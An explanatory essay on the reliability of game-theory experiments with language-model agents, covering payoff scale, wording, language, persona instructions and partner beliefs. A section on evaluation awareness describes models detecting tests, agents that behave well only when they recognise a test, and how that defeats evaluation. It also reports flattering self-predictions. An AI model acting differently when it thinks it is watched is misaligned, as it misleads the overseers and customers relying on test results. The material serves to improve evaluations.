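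Multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change the game, just as quoting prices in cents instead of dollars doesn't change what things cost. Raising the stakes of a single round does change it, so an agent that has delivered 100 small parts might still take the payment for a boiler and not deliver it.

Han and colleagues built their 10,000 matches around this test. Each of five models played copies of itself in matches of ten rounds, and the prompt announced the length. It told a story about a criminal interrogation and listed the payoffs as penalties to minimise: 0 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection and 10 for cooperating with a defector. The researchers multiplied these numbers by ten values from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran every scale in five languages, which gave 200,000 decisions in all. An agent that cared only about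 the listed penalties would cooperate equally often at every scale, but none of the five models did:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate (scale) | Highest cooperation rate (scale) | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (0.25) | 45.2% (1) | 8.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (100) | 49.4% (0.1) | 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (1,000) | 87.2% (0.25) | 19.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (0.01) | 68.0% (5) | 24.3 |
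| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (0.01) | 91.0% (2) | 63.6 |

The highest of ten rates will exceed the lowest even if the scale has no effect, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times to see how wide a range chance would produce. No shuffle produced a range as wide as the real one for Grok, GPT, Gemini or Qwen, and only a handful did for Claude. The researchers also repeated part of the Gemini experiment and got rates within 4 points of the first ones.

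The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between models. Grok was the least cooperative of the five at a scale of 0.01 and the most cooperative at a scale of 2. Averaging the models hides much of the variation across scales, because their cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions. The five-model average varied by only 15 points, while individual models varied by 25 points on average.

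The effect appears in the first round, before either agent has any history to respond to. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 76 points across the scales. An analyst who took first-round cooperation as a sign of trust could mistake a change of units for a large change in trust.

An agent may, however, reasonably care about more than the penalties. If it puts a fixed value on loyalty to its partner, it should cooperate less as the scale rises, because loyalty means giving up more when the penalties are larger. Qwen's results roughly fit this pattern, but Grok's show the opposite trend and don't follow a smooth curve. Grok cooperated 88 per cent of the time at a scale of 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. It is hard to think of an attitude to stakes that would produce this.

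Han and colleagues suggest four possible causes, which their experiment can't separate:

- The story stays the same while the numbers change, so the numbers may carry more or less weight beside it.
- Models may process fractions differently from whole numbers.
- Companies train their models to follow instructions in different ways.
- Models may have learned from human writing to link large numbers with importance.

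The last cause can't be the whole explanation, because people usually respond only modestly to higher stakes, and mostly in the same direction for a given game. When the researchers wrote the penalties with three decimal places instead of two, Gemini's cooperation changed by about 1 point, compared with 10 points for a tenfold change in scale. This rules out extra zeros as the main cause for Gemini, but not other features of the number format. The researchers propose a version of the game that ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers.

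Cooperation also varied with the language of the prompt. At the smallest scale, Grok cooperated 14 per cent of the time in English and 46 per cent in French. At the largest, it always cooperated in English. Claude's average across the scales was 41 per cent in English and 24 per cent in Vietnamese, although it looks steady in the table. Han and colleagues treat the five versions as five different prompts, partly because of the contradictory instructions in Arabic and Chinese, so they don't attribute such differences to language alone.

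The scale also changed the pattern of moves. The researchers' four textbook rules described the play poorly. Across six models, including one that the researchers report separately, about 60 per cent of the ten-move records fit none of the rules, 17 per cent fit more than one and 23 per cent fit exactly one. For four of the five main models, records that fit exactly one rule were much rarer at scales of 0.25 and above than at the two smallest scales. Their share fell from 17.9 to 3.5 per cent for Claude and from 44.6 to 17.1 per cent for Grok. Some of Grok's fall reflects more cooperation, since a match in which both players always cooperate fits three rules.

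Differences between models still account for 45 per cent of the variation in average cooperation rates across combinations of model, language and scale, more than any other single factor. But more than half of the variation comes from other sources, and a cooperation rate measured with one prompt doesn't show how large that part is.

### Telling an agent to be cooperative or selfish

Han and colleagues told half of the agents "You are cooperative" and the other half "You are selfish". The table shows the "cooperative" group's cooperation rate minus the "selfish" group's, in percentage points. A negative number means that the "selfish" agents cooperated more, the opposite of what one would expect.

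| Model | Scales of 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales of 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

Qwen's "cooperative" agents cooperated 7 per cent of the time and its "selfish" agents 80 per cent, so its overall cooperation rate of 43.5 per cent is an average of two very different groups.

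Han and colleagues think the most likely explanation for Qwen and Grok is that the word "cooperative" is ambiguous in this story. A suspect can cooperate with an accomplice by staying silent, or with the interrogator by confessing, which counts as defection. If so, Qwen may have followed its instructions well and only appeared to disobey them. The ambiguity doesn't explain why the effect changed sign for Claude and Gemini between scales of 0.1 and 0.25, since the story was the same at both. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, responded to the instructions as expected at every scale, so the reversal with small numbers isn't universal even among Google's models.

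Instructions to be rational are also unreliable. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that identical instructions to be rational had opposite effects on different families of models. An owner who adds a line about character to an agent's prompt should therefore check how it affects the agent's moves.

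### Familiar words and familiar games

The prisoner's dilemma appears in countless textbooks, so a model may respond to its vocabulary instead of its payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested this with four older open models. They had each model play a copy of itself for 50 rounds and told it to maximise its own total. They then removed the familiar features step by step. The figures are cooperation rates in per cent:

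| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Describes a neutral task with the same payoffs | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Doubles each payoff and adds 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Calls the moves "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". Their behaviour changed when the wording did, although the incentives were the same. In six new dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral names, they cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, defected when the prompt named the game and often cooperated when the same payoffs were presented as a neutral task.

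Doubling the payoffs and adding 1 made little difference to the larger models. This is compatible with the results of Han and colleagues, who used different models and much larger changes of scale, but it suggests that sensitivity to scale varies between models and prompts.

Removing the familiar words doesn't necessarily show what a model would do if it understood the incentives. A cooperation rate near 50 per cent may mean only that the model had no clear way to choose. The way a model has to answer also matters. With the familiar words still in place, Llama 3 70B went from cooperating in every round to defecting in nearly every round when it had to reason step by step.

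In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 12 fairly small open models through five games and tested two kinds of change. Changes that only presented the same information differently, such as listing the moves in another order, had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes to what the agent knew or had to do, such as giving it a selfish character, a shorter memory or an instruction to reason, had a significant effect in 56 of 111.

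Most changes in presentation therefore had no detectable effect, although ten runs per condition would miss small effects. The exceptions were large. Listing the same two moves in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 points for Qwen3 14B and by 40 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody could have known in advance which models would react, so experimenters have to test for such effects even though they usually find none.

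Bin Tareaf also looked for signs that models were repeating experiments they had read about. He changed the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating earned more whatever the partner did. Qwen3 32B never defected in rounds 1 to 9, but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. People often play the original game this way, but in the new version a player who defects in the last round earns less.

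The ultimatum game gave similar evidence. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, usually neither gets anything. People still often reject offers below about a third. When Bin Tareaf changed the game so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, Qwen3 32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, losing 7 and 3 points. It used roughly the human threshold instead of the one that would have earned the most. Only one of the 12 models placed its threshold correctly. Asking a model whether it recognises a game doesn't reveal the problem, because the answers did not predict how the models played.

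### Whom the agent thinks it is playing

An agent may also respond to what it believes about its partner. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told four models, all since superseded, either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. The models played a two-player public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and could put any number of them into a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally.

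In the first experiment, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3 235B, so no model played a copy of itself, even when told it was doing so. When the prompt told both players to put collective welfare first, models contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less per round if told they were playing a copy than if told they were playing a stranger. When the prompt told both to maximise their own points, models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more if told they were playing a copy.

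Much of this effect disappeared in a second experiment, in which the researchers rephrased the prompts, stopped asking for reasoning and stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing. With two selfish players, the difference fell from about 3 points to about half a point or less for both GPT-4o and Claude. Long and Teplica describe the second set of differences as slightly less pronounced, which understates the change. The reminders may have caused part of the original effect, since Claude sometimes mentioned and even counted them in its reasoning.

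A third experiment did use real copies, in groups of four. Claude agents with the collective prompt gave up to 2.5 points more when they knew they were playing themselves, whereas the same kind of instruction was associated with lower contributions in the first experiment. Group size and several other details had also changed, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

Za and colleagues attribute the effect of self-recognition to expected similarity, since a copy of a model is likely to choose as the model does. In their experiments, a model cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices it expected to resemble its own as with a copy of itself.

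The prisoner's dilemma shows why similarity could matter. Suppose a player thinks that its partner will make the same choice as it does with probability q, whichever choice that is. It then expects 3q points from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating looks at least as good when

3q ≥ q + 5(1 − q)

or q ≥ 5/7, about 0.71. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because the player's choice doesn't cause the partner's. But an agent that reasons this way can cooperate with a copy in a single round without trusting it in the usual sense and without any fear of retaliation.

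The same idea could explain why selfish models gave more to a supposed copy in Long and Teplica's first experiment. A point in the common pool returns only 0.8 points to the player who contributes it, but 1.6 if the partner always matches the contribution. The idea doesn't explain why models with the collective prompt gave less.

Many experiments, including Han and colleagues', pair a model only with copies of itself, so their results may not carry over to a market where agents run on different models. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that in the named prisoner's dilemma, any two of their three larger models cooperated in every round, but every pair that included Llama 3 8B fell into almost constant mutual defection.

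### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that detects it is in an experiment might behave better than it would with a real customer. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness". Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that large language models often detect when they are being evaluated. Kovarik and colleagues argued that year that AI testing should allow for sophisticated strategic behaviour.

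Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for such awareness inside six open models. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with its activity on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator, then used the difference to sort other prompts into real conversations and test questions. At the best point in each model, this method rated a random test question as more test-like than a random real message over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

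The models' answers rarely mentioned being tested. Another language model classified their answers to 1,000 questions from an honesty test, with three answers per question, and found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers. The internal signal also did little to predict which prompts would lead a model to comment on being tested. An experimenter therefore can't rule out evaluation awareness by searching an agent's written reasoning for remarks about tests.

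Test questions differ from real messages in style, so part of the internal signal may reflect style. More importantly, Heidari and colleagues measured whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not whether they behave differently during tests. Still, according to the paper, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

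The prisoner's dilemma is especially easy to recognise. Hardly any real customer asks an agent to choose between Option A and Option B for ten rounds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the repair firm's agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise cheats half of the time, and that it is honest if not. If the agent recognises every test, 100 clean tests leave the suspicion at 10 per cent, just as 100 small orders did for the boiler. If it recognises a share r of them, a dishonest agent has a chance of

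(r + (1 − r)/2)¹⁰⁰

of passing them all. With r at 99 per cent, this is 0.61, and 100 clean tests lower the suspicion to 6.3 per cent. With r at 95 per cent, they lower it to 0.9 per cent. A small share of convincing tests is therefore worth more than a large number of obvious ones.

An experimenter can also test for the effect directly by running the same purchase twice, telling the agent once that it is a test and once that it is a live order. If the agent cheats more in the second version, its test results overstate how trustworthy it is. Finding no difference is less conclusive, because the agent may not believe either statement.

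### The case against more prisoner's dilemma experiments

In 2025, some researchers concluded from problems like these that further prisoner's dilemma experiments were unlikely to help predict how advanced agents will behave. They argued that the games are too simple to resemble real dealings, while more complex simulations make it hard to distinguish a willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. They added that models react strongly to framing, have probably seen the classic games in training, and may recognise the tests. Models were also not very good at pursuing goals, so they might have cooperated because they failed to notice an opportunity to gain by defecting, which a more capable model would notice.

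The third point may be the most worrying, because it means that cooperation could disappear as models improve. It was a judgement about the models of 2025 and may not apply to others. An experimenter can check a newer model by asking it to find the move that earns the most.

These critics propose measuring separate properties of agents instead, such as how well an agent judges whether others are trustworthy, whether it keeps commitments that turn out to be against its interests, how easily others can exploit it, and whether it will harm itself to spite a partner. Researchers would measure how much of each property an agent has, and separately study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact. A single property is easier to test in many different ways, including some that don't look like tests.

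This is a good reason to stop treating a cooperation rate as a measure of character, but a weaker reason to abandon simple games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos could identify two words as the cause of near-total cooperation because everything else in their game stayed the same. The same effect would be very hard to isolate in a realistic market with dozens of messages. Han and colleagues could recognise a fault because the theory made an exact prediction, but no theory predicts exactly how often an agent should deliver spare parts.

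Simple games can also help researchers correct a mistaken explanation. In one of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 agents had to agree on a name from a list of ten. When every agent saw the names in the same order, several models agreed almost at once, apparently without negotiating. When each agent got its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long for seven of eight models, and some negotiation did take place. Bin Tareaf had at first drawn the wrong conclusion, and the extra test that corrected it took a few hours of computing.

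Measurements of properties can also depend on wording. Llama 3.3 70B's forgiveness, for example, changed when a prompt mentioned a 1 per cent chance of the match ending. The property approach will be better only if its measurements carry over to new situations more reliably than cooperation rates do, which is not yet known. Its supporters accept that they might leave out an important property, and they think simulations are useful for checking whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcomes. Both sides therefore agree that a game is most valuable when someone has made a prediction about it beforehand.

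There is some evidence that such predictions can succeed. Za and colleagues used each model's behaviour in 5 to 10 scenarios to predict its behaviour in others. On average, their method explained 51 per cent of the variation in the new scenarios, and at best 70 per cent. This is much better than nothing but still leaves large errors. If cooperation rates in the new scenarios have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions that explain 51 per cent of the variation will typically miss by about

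20 × √(1 − 0.51) = 14 points

The new scenarios were also games, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict behaviour in a real market.

### A test across many settings

A better experiment would vary the features that have changed results in the past:

| What to vary | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Cooperate" and "Defect", neutral names, and each pair in both orders | The agent responds to a word or a position |
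| Language | Translations that a speaker has checked for contradictions | The score applies to only one language |
| Scale | The same payoffs in cents, dollars and thousands | The agent responds to the units |
| Game | The prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and a version where cooperation always pays | The agent repeats a familiar result |
| Partner | Scripted players, copies, other models and people | The agent cooperates only with its own kind |
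| Appearance | An abstract game and an ordinary purchase with the same incentives | The agent behaves well only in obvious tests |

Six wordings, three languages, five scales, four games, four partners and two appearances give 2,880 combinations. An experimenter doesn't need to test all of them, because a random sample shows how much the results vary. It is usually better to test many settings a few times than a few settings many times. Suppose that the agent's true cooperation rate varies between settings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that matches within a setting vary by 30 points. With k settings and n matches in each, the standard error of the overall average is

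√(20²/k + 30²/(kn))

For 1,000 matches, this is 6.4 points with 10 settings of 100 matches each, and 1.7 points with 200 settings of 5 matches each. The cost need not be high. Han and colleagues spent $4 to $67 per model for 40,000 decisions, although models that reason at length would cost more.

Results should include the variation as well as the average. Across the ten scales, Grok 4.20 cooperated 71 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 21 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 41 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 3. Grok's average is better, but Claude's rate at an untested scale is easier to predict. Anyone for whom a single bad outcome would be serious should also look at the worst setting. The results need to include the variation for every feature in the table, because Claude's rate was steady across scales but not across languages.

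To check whether the results predict anything, the experimenter should set aside whole settings, such as a scale, a wording or a game, and forecast the agent's behaviour there from the rest. For example, averaging the cooperation rates at scales of 10 and 1,000 gives a forecast for a scale of 100 of 87 per cent for Grok and 42 per cent for Claude. The actual rates were 65 and 41 per cent, so the forecast was 22 points too high for Grok and 1 point too high for Claude. If the experimenter sets aside only some matches from each setting, the forecast will look accurate because it is based on other matches with the same prompts.

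Asking the agent for the forecast doesn't work well, though it would be simpler. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' predictions about themselves and their behaviour in nine kinds of test. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Models seem to describe how AI assistants usually behave, and their descriptions tend to be flattering.

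The experimenter should also decide in advance what counts as success. Bin Tareaf uses three grades for claims about how models behave. A claim is exploratory if it holds for at least one model under the standard prompt. It is robust if the effect keeps its direction in at least 80 per cent of the prompt variations, for models from at least three families, and doesn't reverse when the payoffs change. It is transferable if the effect also matches human results in size and apparent cause. Only one of his findings, that groups of agents settle on a shared name, was robust, and none was transferable. He published his main measures and margins before the first run but added the grades later, so they are more useful for planning the next study than for confirming his own.

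For the household, it matters more that the measurements match the agent's behaviour in real sales than that they match human behaviour. Some of the settings held back for the final check should therefore closely resemble the intended use, with the seller's actual prompt, the customer's language, and orders for both a 20-dollar part and a 2,000-dollar boiler.
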